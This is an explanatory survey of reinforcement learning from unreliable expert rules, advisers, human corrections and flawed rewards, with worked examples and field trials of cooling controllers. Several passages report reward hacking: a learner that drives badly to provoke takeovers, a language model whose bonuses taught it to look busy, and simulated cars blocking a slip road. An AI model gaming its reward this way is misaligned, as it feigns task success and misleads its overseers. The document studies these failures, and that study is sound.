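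In 1990, Towell, Shavlik and Michiel Noordewier tested KBANN on promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. They had 106 DNA sequences, half of them promoters, and a set of rules from the biological literature. The rules were so strict that they recognised none of the promoters. They tested each sequence on a network trained on the other 105. KBANN made 4 errors in total, and an ordinary network without the rules made 8. The difference is only four sequences, but it suggests that rules that are useless on their own can still help a learner. Richard Maclin and Shavlik later used the same method to put advice into a network that estimates Q-values.

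### Accuracy from agreement alone

KBANN needs correctly labeled examples, which are often expensive. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that does without them. Users write rules that each label a case +1 or −1, or 0 if the rule doesn't apply. In a spam filter, an example from *The Lean Data Scientist* (2022), one rule might label every email with a link as spam, and another might label every email from a known contact as safe. Such rules are often wrong and contradict each other. The program estimates each rule's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, combines the rules' labels into a probability for each case, and trains an ordinary classifier on those probabilities. Snorkel is a popular system that works this way.

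Three rules are enough to show how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose charging a battery early pays on half of all days, and three rules vote each day, +1 for "it will pay" and −1 for "it won't". Let Y be the truth, also +1 or −1, and v₁ the vote of rule 1. The rule's correlation with the truth is

a₁ = average of v₁ × Y

The value a₁ is 1 for a rule that is always right, 0 for a coin toss and −1 for a rule that is always wrong. The rule's accuracy is (1 + a₁)/2.

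The engineer doesn't know Y but can multiply the votes of two rules. Since Y × Y = 1, the product v₁v₂ equals (v₁Y)(v₂Y). If each rule is equally accurate on both kinds of day, and the rules make their mistakes independently, the average of this product is a₁a₂. Suppose the records show

a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.40, a₂a₃ = 0.30

which means that the pairs agree on 74%, 70% and 65% of days. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives

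a₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64

so a₁ = 0.8. Then a₂ = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and a₃ = 0.40/0.8 = 0.5. The three rules are right 90%, 80% and 75% of the time, and the engineer has found this out without knowing the right answer for a single day. With more than three rules, a program can repeat the calculation for every group of three and average the results, as *Comprehensively identifying Long Covid articles with human-in-the-loop machine learning* (2022) explains.

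A majority vote of these rules would be right 91.5% of the time, slightly more often than the best rule alone. If rules 2 and 3 both contradict rule 1, the odds are 4 to 3 that they are right.

Ratner and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the error shrinks with the number of unlabelled examples at the same rate as it would with labelled ones. They tested the method on extracting facts from genetics, drug and news texts. It raised the average F1 score, which penalises both false and missed findings, by 2.34 points over a method that labelled the text by matching it to a database.

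The equation a₁² = 0.64 has a second solution, −0.8, which leads to accuracies of 10%, 20% and 25%. These would produce exactly the same agreement, so the engineer has to assume that most of the rules are better than guessing. Accuracy also doesn't measure the controller's return, because it ignores how much each mistake reduces it.

### Rules copied from one textbook

Now suppose rules 2 and 3 come from the same textbook and always give the same vote. Rule 1 is still right 90% of the time and the copied rule 80%. The products are now 0.48, 0.48 and 1, so the same calculation gives

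a₁² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 1, so a₁ = 0.48

a₂² = 0.48 × 1 / 0.48, so a₂ = 1

The engineer would conclude that the copied rule is always right and that the best rule is right only 74% of the time. If all three rules came from the textbook, they would all appear perfect, however bad the textbook was.

With only three rules, the engineer has three measurements for three unknowns, so none is left to check the assumption that the rules are independent. A fourth rule from another source provides a check. If it is right 75% of the time, the calculation with rules 1, 2 and 4 gives a₁ = 0.8, while rules 1, 2 and 3 give 0.48. The two results conflict, so some of the rules aren't independent, but an engineer who averages the results without comparing them first will miss this.

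Ratner and colleagues let users tell the program which rules are linked, for example because two are similar or one corrects the other's mistakes. The program then estimates how strong each link is. This works when the engineer knows where the rules came from, but it is harder with rules from a language model, which may have taken a whole page of them from one source.

Estimates can also fail without any copying. *REALM* (2026) trains a language model on answers from several annotators and learns one reliability score for each, again without access to the correct answers. It ranked the annotators correctly in every test. On tasks with several possible answers, annotators whose true score was 0.9 received estimates between 0.81 and 0.99. But on one task with only two possible answers, even the reliable annotator received 0.28.

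### Judging advisers by rewards

A controller has something that a labelling program lacks, because it can try an action and see the reward. Love, Ajoodha and Rosman, in *Should I Trust You?*, use this in a method called CLUE (Cautiously Learning with Unreliable Experts), which is also the subject of a master's thesis, Love's *Learning who to trust* (2022). After each decision, advisers may say which action would have been best. The learner compares this with its own Q-values and counts the advice as right or wrong. If x out of n pieces of advice were right, the adviser's reliability score is

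(x + 1)/(n + 2)

An adviser with no record starts with a score of 0.5, and one who was right 7 times out of 8 has a score of 0.8. When the learner returns to a state for which it has advice from one adviser, it follows that advice with probability equal to the adviser's score.

When several advisers disagree, the program calculates how likely each action is to be the best. Suppose there are eight actions, an adviser with a score of 0.9 recommends the first, and two advisers with scores of 0.6 both recommend the second. If an adviser who is wrong is equally likely to recommend any of the other actions, the second action has a 62% chance of being the best and the first has a 35% chance. Two mediocre advisers would seldom pick the same wrong action by chance, so their agreement is strong evidence, but it should count for much less if they learned from the same source.

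Love and colleagues tested CLUE on 100 randomly generated problems with 1,024 states and eight actions, for 80,000 decisions each. With an adviser who was always right, CLUE learned faster than an unadvised learner, but more slowly than one that followed all advice. With an adviser who was always wrong, CLUE did about as well as the unadvised learner, while the learner that followed all advice never found the best policy. With seven advisers whose accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, CLUE learned about as fast as the learner that followed all advice from a perfect adviser, partly because seven advisers gave it more advice.

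CLUE ranked the seven advisers correctly, but its scores were too close to the middle. The adviser who was always right received 0.82 and the one who was always wrong 0.11. One likely reason is that the learner judges advice by its own Q-values, which are poor at first. It may therefore mark good advice as wrong early on, when that advice would be most useful.

The test was also easier than most control problems, because each decision was separate and the reward came immediately. With thermostat setback, the penalty comes hours later, so the learner would need to estimate later outcomes well before it could judge an adviser. CLUE counts advice as right only if it is the best action, so an adviser who always recommends the second-best action gets the same score as one who always recommends the worst.

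Some advisers are so consistently wrong that a learner can use their mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) had simulated trainers judge a learner's moves in a small *Pac-Man* game as right or wrong. Eight trainers, whose accuracy ranged from 20% to 90%, each commented on about a fifth of the moves. The learner's estimates of their reliability converged to the true values, and it learned faster than one that assumed every trainer was right 80% of the time. In separate runs with one trainer, a trainer who was correct 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was correct 80% of the time, because the learner learned to reverse the verdicts. Reversing a verdict helps most when there are only two possible answers, because knowing that one of eight actions is wrong still leaves seven.

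### When most advisers are wrong

Some learners have no reward to check advisers against, because the advisers' preferences are what they learn the reward from. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, study this case. Experts compare pairs of recordings of a robot's behaviour, and the program learns a reward R together with a trust score α for each expert. It assumes that an expert prefers the first recording with probability

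1/(1 + e^(−α(R₁ − R₂)))

A positive α means the expert agrees with the learned reward, a value near zero means the expert is guessing, and a negative value means the program should reverse the expert's choices. But reversing the sign of R and of every α leaves this probability unchanged so, as with the three rules, agreement doesn't show whether a group is mostly right or mostly wrong.

The program follows the majority of experts because it starts with a reward of zero and equal trust in every expert. With three reliable experts and one who always preferred the worse recording, it learned the right reward in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three who always preferred the worse recording, it learned the reversed reward every time. When the program instead started with a large random reward, it succeeded in only 36% of runs, even though most of the experts were reliable.

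### Learning from a weak peer

Wang, Guo and colleagues, in *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, treat a flawed expert as a "peer" whose actions are informative but unreliable. They don't estimate how reliable the peer is. Instead, they change how the learner scores its agreement with the peer:

score = agreement in the same situation − agreement between randomly paired situations

Suppose the peer chooses action 1 in three situations and action 0 in a fourth. A policy that copies all four choices agrees with the peer every time. If its choices and the peer's were paired at random, they would agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, so the policy scores 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. A policy that always chooses action 1 scores zero because it agrees 75% of the time whether the choices are matched by situation or paired at random.

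The subtraction can recover a good policy from a biased expert. Suppose an overcautious operator opens a valve 40% of the time when it should be open and 10% of the time when it should be closed, and the two cases are equally common. A learner that copies the operator's more frequent choice never opens the valve. The operator's overall rate of opening it is 25%. A learner that uses the corrected score opens the valve in the cases where the operator's rate is above 25%, which are the cases where it should be open.

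Wang and colleagues prove that with two actions and enough data, this recovers the correct policy as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%, as they do in the valve example (60% and 10%). The proof assumes that the error rates are the same in every situation that calls for the same action, so it doesn't cover an operator who always makes the same mistake at one valve.

They tested the method on four video games by copying players whose training had stopped early. The figures are scores averaged over three runs, with the subtracted term at half weight.

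| Game | Imperfect player | Ordinary copy | Corrected copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 15.1 | 14.7 | 16.6 |
| *Boxing* | 67.5 | 56.2 | 75.6 |
| *Enduro* | 150.1 | 138.9 | 230.9 |
| *Freeway* | 21.9 | 22.0 | 22.4 |

The corrected copies beat the players they had learned from, but the margin was wide only in *Enduro*. The weight has to be chosen carefully, because at full weight the *Freeway* score fell to 8.9. Wang and colleagues note that the correction may also help by pushing the learner towards definite choices in games where the best policy is definite.

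In another test, two learners each saw a different half of the information about a game and treated the other learner as the peer. In *Breakout* they scored 264 and 269, compared with 148 and 138 when each trained alone.

### Separating doubt from even odds

All these methods estimate reliability from the outside. An adviser can also say how sure they are, but a single probability is a poor way to do it. "50%" could mean that a square on a map is safe half the time, or that the adviser has no idea. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two with subjective logic, in which an opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, with

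b + d + u = 1

To get a single probability, a program calculates b + a × u, where a is the probability it would use without any advice. Known even odds are b = 0.5, d = 0.5 and u = 0, while complete ignorance is u = 1. The difference matters if a program averages its advisers' probabilities. Suppose one adviser says 90% and another, who knows nothing, has to say 50%. The average is 70%, although the second adviser has added no information. If the second opinion is instead recorded as u = 1, the program can ignore it and keep the 90%.

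Dagenais and David combine opinions differently. In their set-up, their method amounts to multiplying the odds of an action by (b + u)/(d + u). Suppose a learner can move in four directions with a probability of 25% each, so the odds of moving right are 1 to 3. An adviser who believes there is a hole on the right gives that move d = 0.5 and u = 0.5. This halves the odds to 1 to 6, a probability of 14%, which becomes 16% after the program rescales the four probabilities to add up to 100%.

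This formula has two drawbacks. Even odds and complete ignorance both multiply the odds by 1, so the program loses the distinction that motivated the method. And if an adviser is completely certain that a square is a hole (d = 1), the probability of moving there falls to zero. If that adviser is wrong, the advice could do as much damage as a wrong ban.

The 2025 experiments in *Complex Model Transformations* used a frozen lake of 12 × 12 squares, a fifth of them holes. Before training, one of the researchers rated 5% or 10% of the squares. The program then gave all the ratings a fixed level of uncertainty. The table shows how many of 10,000 episodes reached the goal, averaged over 30 runs. Without advice, the learner reached it in 698 episodes.

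| Uncertainty | 10% of squares rated | 5% of squares rated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

A small amount of confident advice helped the learner a great deal. At an uncertainty of 0.6 or more, the gains over the unadvised learner were no longer statistically significant. The adviser could see the whole map, so the experiment varied the doubt the program attached to good advice, not how often the advice was wrong. Doubt could only do harm in this setup, because it weakened ratings that were worth following. The experiment therefore can't show whether stated doubt protects a learner from an adviser's mistakes. That would also depend on whether advisers are less sure when they are wrong, and Kahneman and Klein's work on expert confidence gives little reason to expect that they are.

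In an earlier experiment, Dagenais and David let the uncertainty vary from square to square. Two advisers stood at the start and the goal, and each rated 10% of the squares. The program treated their ratings as less certain for squares further from them. The learner reached the goal 7,552 times, compared with 607 without advice. This setup is more realistic, since people usually know their own area best. But the researchers themselves chose how uncertainty increased with distance, and the program didn't check that choice against the advisers' mistakes.

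### What one score hides

Most of these methods give each adviser a single score, and CLUE explicitly assumes that an adviser is equally reliable in every state. Suppose a heating engineer chooses correctly between two settings every time in houses with gas furnaces, but only 20% of the time in houses with heat pumps. If the two kinds of house are equally common, the engineer's score is 60%, barely better than guessing. A controller with a separate score for each kind of house could follow the advice for furnaces, reverse it for heat pumps, and be right 90% of the time.

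In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) measured how much a learner gains by choosing which teacher to ask. Four simulated teachers compared recordings of a robot's behaviour, and each was reliable only in some situations. A walking robot earned a reward of 259 when the program picked a teacher at random for each comparison, and 890 when it picked the best-suited teacher. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the reward rose from 396 to 756, though results varied widely between runs. The conditions were ideal, because the researchers told the program what each teacher was good at.

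Learning an expert's reliability from their answers is harder. Hosseini and colleagues tested an expert who randomly reversed a quarter or half of the comparisons. The trust score ended up near zero or slightly positive, so the program mostly ignored the expert. An expert who is right about furnaces and wrong about heat pumps could get the same score, even though a program that knew which system a house had could use every answer by reversing the ones about heat pumps.

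Uneven reliability also distorts estimates based on agreement. Suppose three rules are always right on easy days, which are half of all days, and no better than a coin toss on hard ones. Each is right 75% of the time. The average product of any two votes is 1 on easy days and 0 on hard days, or 0.5 overall. The three-rule formula then gives a² = 0.5, and an accuracy of 85%. This estimate is too high because the rules share the same hard days, even though they are independent on each kind of day. If all three were always wrong on the hard days, they would agree every day, and the formula would give an accuracy of 100% when they were right half the time.

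The obvious remedy is to score the adviser separately for each kind of situation, which Yamagata and colleagues suggest as a next step. This requires more data. With 100 pieces of advice from an adviser who is right 80% of the time, the standard error of the estimate is 4 percentage points. If the engineer divides the advice evenly among ten kinds of situation, the standard error for each kind rises to about 13 points. Someone also has to decide how to divide the situations into kinds, a problem that Love and colleagues leave aside as too difficult to solve in general.

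A program can instead learn how expertise varies. Hosseini and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Czempin and colleagues that does this with a neural network. The method assumes that no adviser is systematically wrong, and it uses a set of trusted preferences to choose the final model. An engineer without such a set can start from known differences, such as the equipment an adviser has worked with, and split an adviser's reliability score only where there is enough advice on both sides of the split to show that reliability differs.

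## Experiments in which the reward is wrong too

Every check that uses the return to judge advice depends on the reward measuring what people want. If the reward leaves something out, a test that reruns episodes with and without a rule can reject a good rule.

Suppose a learned controller at a waterworks starts a pump six times a day to catch cheap electricity. An experienced operator has a rule against frequent switching, which would limit the pump to one start and cost €3 more a day in electricity. The reward counts only electricity, so the measured difference is −3 and the rule fails. But if each start causes €1 of wear, the five avoided starts save €5:

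true difference = measured difference + difference in what the reward leaves out = −3 + 5 = +2

As with a faulty simulator, replaying more days wouldn't help.

The rule comes from a real water utility, described by Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski (2022) in *The Pump Scheduling Problem*. Its specialists want to avoid frequent switching to protect the equipment, and its operators generally use each of the four pumps at most once a day. The researchers acknowledge that the benefit to the pumps is difficult to measure. In heating, according to Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, switching on and off is the main cause of wear in a heat pump's compressor, yet learned controllers for buildings typically optimise only energy cost and comfort.

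The test's mistakes also favor rules that neglect whatever the reward omits. A rule that protects something outside the reward only lowers the return, so the test tends to discard it. If the reward omits pump wear, a rule that saves electricity by wearing out the pump passes the test.

### Learning from a flawed reward and flawed corrections

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, train a learner on a proxy reward and a human's corrective actions, both of which are flawed. They expect the reward and the human to be wrong in different situations, so that each can make up for the other's errors. Their algorithm, ICoPro, repeats three steps.

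First, the learner acts, usually for a few thousand steps, and the program picks short segments from the recording. A person looks at each segment and may name a better action for one of its steps.

Second, the program adjusts the Q-values until the learner's choice matches the person's in 98% of the corrected situations. For each one it reduces

loss = highest value of [Q(s, a) + margin] − Q(s, corrected action)

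where the margin is 0 for the corrected action and 0.05 for every other. If the learner rates the corrected action at 5.00 and the best alternative at 5.02, the loss is 5.02 + 0.05 − 5.00 = 0.07. It falls to zero once the corrected action leads by 0.05.

Third, the learner trains on the flawed reward in the ordinary way, which also carries the corrected values back to earlier situations. The program keeps applying the loss from the second step so the reward doesn't undo the corrections. It also applies this loss in situations nobody has corrected, using the action a recent copy of the learner would choose. This keeps the policy from changing too abruptly and reduces the number of corrections needed.

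Jiang and colleagues tested ICoPro on a simulated motorway and ten video games, with corrections for at most 1% of the learner's steps. In most tests, the corrections came from another trained program. The table shows scores in four of the games, and its fourth column gives the better of two correction-only methods.

| Game | Adviser | Flawed reward only | Corrections only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
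| *Boxing* | 66.1 | 2.0 | 25.0 | 61.5 |
| *Seaquest* | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 |
| *Alien* | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 |
| *Hero* | 26,866 | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 |

Using both signals was usually best, but only with enough corrections. With half as many corrections in *Hero*, the score from using both signals fell to 17,863, below the score from using the reward alone.

These games provide little evidence about repairing a wrong reward. Their flawed reward recorded whether the player gained or lost points, but not how many, and the advisers had trained on the same reward for up to twenty times as long as the learners. The advisers' corrections may just have passed on the results of that longer training.

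The motorway task is a better test, because the adviser had trained on a different reward. One of the flawed rewards gave 2 for high speed and subtracted only 1 for a crash, before rescaling. Another penalised crashes and rewarded nothing. With 1,500 corrections over 150,000 steps, the learner learned to drive much like the adviser under each flawed reward. Without corrections, its driving was unstable and often stayed poor.

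The researchers then replaced some of the corrections with random actions. Replacing up to a quarter of them did little harm, and with half of them random the learner still did much better than an adviser who moved randomly that often. The researchers also tried weaker players as advisers, whose mistakes were less random. The learner usually overcame these mistakes too, but more corrections from a weak adviser tended to lower its score.

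In a test with real people, a program trained with 500 corrections and a reward that only penalised crashes drove fast and crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for a program that only copied the corrections.

ICoPro can't detect which signal is wrong when the person's corrections and the reward disagree. It weights them equally, and Jiang and colleagues suggest changing the weights if the engineer expects one to be worse. They leave open which kinds of error in one signal the other can correct. If the pump controller's reward omits wear and the person correcting the controller doesn't know the repair costs, combining the two signals doesn't correct the omission.

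### Replacing the reward with human takeovers

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, do without a reward. A person watches the learner drive and takes over whenever it does something undesirable. At each step of a takeover, the program trains the Q-value of the person's action towards +1 and that of the learner's intended action towards −1. It then spreads these values to other situations by the usual update with the reward set to zero:

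Q(s, a) = γ × highest Q-value in the next state

With γ = 0.9, an action that leads to a situation where the best action is worth 1 gets a value of 0.9.

A simpler design would give the learner a reward of 1 for every step under human control. When the researchers tried this, the learner drove badly because that made the person take over.

Peng and colleagues trained a learner this way in a driving simulator for 40,000 steps, with a human in control for about 37% of them. It then reached its destination on 86% of drives on new roads. The best ordinary learner they tested, which had a reward and trained for a million steps, reached its destination on 82%. Training with a person caused about 77 crashes, compared with at least 1,700 for the learners trained without one.

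Five people rated this method and three others that learn from takeovers on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave it 4.8 for doing what they intended, 4.8 for performance and 4.7 for lack of stress. The best scores among the other methods were 4.0, 3.7 and 4.5. Part of the advantage came from making the learner's actions less jittery, which is unrelated to dropping the reward.

The method assumes that the person can do the task, always shows a desirable action and stays attentive throughout training. It also treats a lack of intervention as approval. Let κ be the chance that an undesirable action by the learner gets past the person, ε the chance that the person's own action is undesirable, and ψ the share of steps under human control. Peng and colleagues prove that, on average, the chance of an undesirable action at any step of training is at most

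κ + εψ

With κ = 1%, ε = 2% and ψ = 37%, this is about 1.7%. An operator who knows that switching wears out the pump would step in, and their decision would stand regardless of any saving in electricity. An operator who doesn't know this would allow almost every harmful start, so κ would be large. The method would also preserve any wrong rule that the operator believed.

Adding the simulator's own reward lowered the success rate from 86% to 76%, and from 73% to 47% in a second simulator. Peng and colleagues suspect that the reward didn't match what people wanted. But they don't report how much results varied between runs with the reward, and in the first simulator the version with the reward crashed slightly less often in tests. Jiang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that fixed targets of +1 and −1 don't combine well with rewards on other scales. When they adapted the method to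 occasional corrections, adding a reward helped in some games and hurt in others.

### Letting the reward overrule the human

Other researchers doubt that takeovers deserve so much trust. *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers by people remotely controlling humanoid robots as mixed in quality. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF, which penalises the moment a takeover begins, so it doesn't rely on the person's correction being nearly optimal.

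*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated robot arm. They tended to step in when progress had stalled rather than after a single bad action, and their corrections were often poor. The robot's final policy usually preferred other actions to these corrections, with Q-values at least as high.

Their method therefore treats a correction as a suggestion to explore. It pays a bonus for each corrected step, but uses two critics to keep the learner from seeking takeovers. One critic learns from the task reward alone. The other calculates

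value = task reward + bonus + γ × the first critic's value for the next step

The bonus raises the value of the person's action without raising the value of the mistakes that led to the takeover. As takeovers become rare, so do new bonuses, and the task reward increasingly determines the learner's behavior. The learner also imitates the corrections, but with a small weight.

In simulation, this method learned faster than proxy value propagation. On a real two-armed robot, it put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 attempts, while a similar method without the bonus never succeeded. In a pouring task, it succeeded in 70% of ten attempts, compared with 30% for the method without the bonus.

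These results support letting the reward overrule people when the reward is nearly complete. If the task is to put a pen in a bowl, success covers most of what anyone wants. But Teegavarapu and colleagues judged the corrections by Q-values learned from the task reward, so the actions of a person who moved slowly to spare the gripper would have looked poor too. The pump operator would also seem mistaken by this measure.

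### Bonuses for looking busy

An engineer who knows that the reward is too sparse may add bonuses for signs of progress, but these can be wrong too. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter language model to repair software. The model received a reward of 1 if its repair passed the tests and 0 otherwise. The algorithm learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing when they all score 0, as they nearly always did. Within about 30 training steps, the model's answers shrank to around four tokens (words or pieces of words).

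Over five more runs, Verma made changes that included adding bonuses for answer length, the commands the model ran, their output and the changes it made to the code. Attempts now had different scores, so the algorithm could learn from them, and the last run stayed stable for 146 steps. But only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model solved no new kinds of problem because, according to Verma, the bonuses had taught it to look busy.

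The evidence for that explanation is limited. The average reward was 0.196 early in the last run and 0.181 at the end, so the model can't have become much better at collecting the bonuses. Verma also blames the small set of about 280 problems and the model's limits. The runs show that bonuses can keep training going without the model learning the task.

Theory suggests that this depends on more than the reward's accuracy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some errors in a reward are harmless or even speed up learning, depending on the initial policy and the algorithm. It also finds that rewarding partly correct answers can hinder learning.

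### Should some rules bind regardless of reward?

The best argument for judging expert rules by the reward is that a rule exempt from testing can stay wrong forever. An expert can defend almost any habit by saying it prevents some harm that nobody measures. If engineers always accepted this defense, they would be back to trusting experts whose rules have never been fairly tested.

The reward is also a human guess, and its author may know less about pumps than the operator. Donâncio and colleagues wrote two rewards for their utility and don't assume that either leads to the best policy. A learner may also exploit whatever the reward leaves out. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used several simulations where this happens. In one, a pandemic policy whose reward left out the political cost of lockdowns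 kept strict restrictions even when infections were low. In another, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed blocked a slip road so other vehicles couldn't join the motorway. A rule against blocking the slip road would have lowered the measured return, so a replay test would have rejected it.

The two possible mistakes can also differ greatly in cost. Obeying the switching rule costs €3 a day, or about €1,100 a year. If a failed pump costs €20,000, the rule is worth keeping if it lowers the yearly chance of failure by more than 5.5 percentage points. An engineer who can't exclude a reduction that large has a reason to keep the rule while investigating.

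But a hard constraint needs exceptions, because its author can't foresee every situation. The water utility normally runs one pump at a time, but allows more when demand is exceptionally high. A sensible policy is to make a rule binding when the harm it prevents is severe and would appear too late to learn from. The learner can follow or break other rules according to the reward, once the engineer has checked that the reward covers the reason for each rule.

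### Ways to settle a conflict

The easiest way to check is to ask the expert the reason for the rule. If the operator says that less switching saves electricity, the reward already measures this and the failed test counts against the rule. If the reason is to reduce wear, the test hasn't addressed it. Donâncio and colleagues give such reasons for the utility's other rules. Operators keep at least three metres of water in the tanks as a reserve for unexpected situations, and let the level fall during the day so that the water stays fresh. An expert who can't give a reason may still be right, like the neonatal nurses who could detect infections but couldn't say how.

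Once the engineer knows the reason, they can add it to the reward and repeat the test. A rough estimate of the cost is often enough. The switching rule costs €3 and avoids five starts, so it saves money if each start costs more than €0.60. The engineer only needs to know whether a start costs more or less than that.

Ahmed and colleagues estimated the cost of each heat pump start by dividing the €2,000 price of a new compressor by the 150,000 starts it should last, which gives 1.3 cents. If starting the water pump cost that little, the rule would save only 7 cents a day, and the engineer would have good reason to drop it.

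Penalising wear in the reward doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour, though. Ahmed and colleagues trained two algorithms on the same reward, including this penalty, and tested them in two simulated fortnights, one of peak heating demand and one of typical demand.

| Controller | Starts per day, peak | Starts per day, typical |
|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 1.07 | 1.50 |
| SAC | 0 | 0 |
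| PPO | 4.29 | 2.64 |

SAC kept the compressor running at varying power, while PPO switched it between off and full power. SAC also kept the house more comfortable, but raised the energy cost by 11.5% in the peak fortnight and 53% in the typical one. The researchers didn't train either algorithm without the charge, so it isn't clear how much the charge contributed to these results.

The new term also had a flaw, because it counted the compressor as running at anything above 0.1% of its capacity. Ahmed and colleagues note that a real compressor can't run steadily below about 10–20%. SAC's average setting in the typical fortnight was 9.8%, so a real compressor would probably have had to switch off at times, and the result of zero starts may not hold in a real house.

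If nobody can put a price on the missing term, a program can learn it from people's preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the engineer's reward and add a correction:

repaired reward = engineer's reward + learned correction

The program trains a policy on the current reward and shows people its episodes alongside those of a reference policy, such as the controller already in use. People say which episode they prefer, and the program adjusts the correction to match. If the original reward ranked the two episodes correctly, the program is designed to leave that reward unchanged. Otherwise, it favours lowering the reward of the worse episode, because flawed rewards are usually too high for bad behaviour. It then trains a new policy and repeats the process.

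In simulations of a pandemic, insulin treatment, motorway traffic and a small gardening task, the repaired rewards led to better policies than the reference ones. The method usually needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the preferences came from the true reward, with some random errors, not from people. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so the repair was incomplete. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also assumed that people's preferences cover everything that matters. An operator comparing two days of pumping can't see the wear on the pump. The comparison would at least have to show the number of starts, and the operator would have to know how starts wear the pump.

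Measuring failures would give the most direct evidence. Suppose frequent switching raises a pump's yearly chance of failure from 5% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, an engineer would need about 430 pump-years of records with frequent switching and another 430 without. A utility that ran two of its four pumps each way would need 215 years. Pooling records from many utilities would be faster, but the pumps that switch most may also be older or work harder. An earlier sign of wear, such as vibration, could shorten the wait if the engineer had evidence that it predicts failures.

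## Evidence from controllers in use

Few learned controllers have run real equipment alongside the rules they were meant to replace. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review by Wang and Hong, in which only 11% of the studies on reinforcement learning in buildings had tested a controller in a real building. The best-known field trials cover cooling plants, balloons, video streaming and data networks. In most of them, the experts' rules worked reasonably well and had subtler faults than the rules in the laboratory experiments.

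### Cooling two sites

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a learned controller at a university campus and at a complex with shops, flats, restaurants and a clinic. Both sites' cooling systems already ran on a "sequence of operations", a set of rules that decides which machines run and at what settings. The rules came from Trane, a building-management company, and were tuned before the trial, so they were probably better than those in an average building.

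The two controllers alternated daily for three months. The researchers ignored the first two hours after every switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and similar demand for cooling. The learned controller used 13% less energy in the complex and 9% less on the campus. It saved most in cool weather with low demand, because at high demand the machines run close to capacity and the controller has few options. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so the saving over a whole year could be smaller in a hot climate.

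Every five minutes, the learned controller considers up to 100,000 combinations of settings. Ten neural networks predict the energy use and the important sensor readings over the next 15 minutes. The program rejects a combination if

average predicted reading + disagreement among the networks > limit

Suppose the limit on the water temperature is 45°F (7.2°C) and the networks' average prediction for a combination of settings is 44.5°F. The program adds the networks' disagreement to the average, so the combination passes if they disagree by 0.3°F and fails if they disagree by 0.8°F. Among the combinations that pass, the program usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again after adding the disagreement. In 5% of decisions it explores instead, favouring settings that look promising but uncertain.

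One of Trane's rules set a constant temperature for the water from the cooling towers. The learned controller usually set it lower. This made the towers use more power, but the chillers, which do the rest of the cooling, used less, and total power use fell.

Another saving came from compensating for a faulty sensor. A chiller's own thermometer sometimes read 2°F higher than the one in the shared pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. A rule that set the chiller to 45°F would have delivered water at 43°F, colder than necessary. The learned controller set it to 47°F. Such a rule is correct when written but becomes wrong as the sensors drift. Drift also causes problems for a learned controller, because its data become outdated as soon as somebody recalibrates the thermometer.

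### Rules stricter than the experts' own practice

The learned controller had to obey 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. The building managers could easily say whether a given situation broke a rule, but they had never needed to write all the rules down. Some of the constraints they wrote contradicted each other, which left the controller with no permissible action, and control went back to Trane's rules.

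Luo and colleagues found other mistakes by comparing the two controllers' decisions. Several times, Trane's controller had taken an action that the learned controller would have chosen if the constraints had allowed it. Some limits on sensor readings were so tight that both controllers broke them. The researchers and Trane relaxed these constraints. A learned controller can't gather evidence against a hard constraint on its own, but here the evidence came from a second controller that didn't have to obey the same list.

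A chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team therefore used a hand-written rule to set the number of chillers running and left everything else to the learned controller.

Expert knowledge was also useful for testing. The old controller's records contained almost the same actions every day, so networks trained on them learned to ignore the actions. Ordinary measures of accuracy didn't reveal this. The researchers wrote down a few dozen relationships that experts expected and the data confirmed. For example, two chillers use more energy than one when demand is about 200 tons (a ton is roughly 3.5 kW of cooling), but less when it is 800 tons. They used the networks' average error on these relationships to decide whether to deploy a new version. A wrong relationship could have made them reject a good version, but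 it couldn't have controlled the plant directly. They eventually trained the networks only on data from days when the learned controller ran, although they had about ten times as much from Trane's controller.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classifies this work as two live experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. The survey doesn't count the cooling of Google's own data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning because no public primary source confirms it, although Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one used there.

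### Balloons over the Pacific

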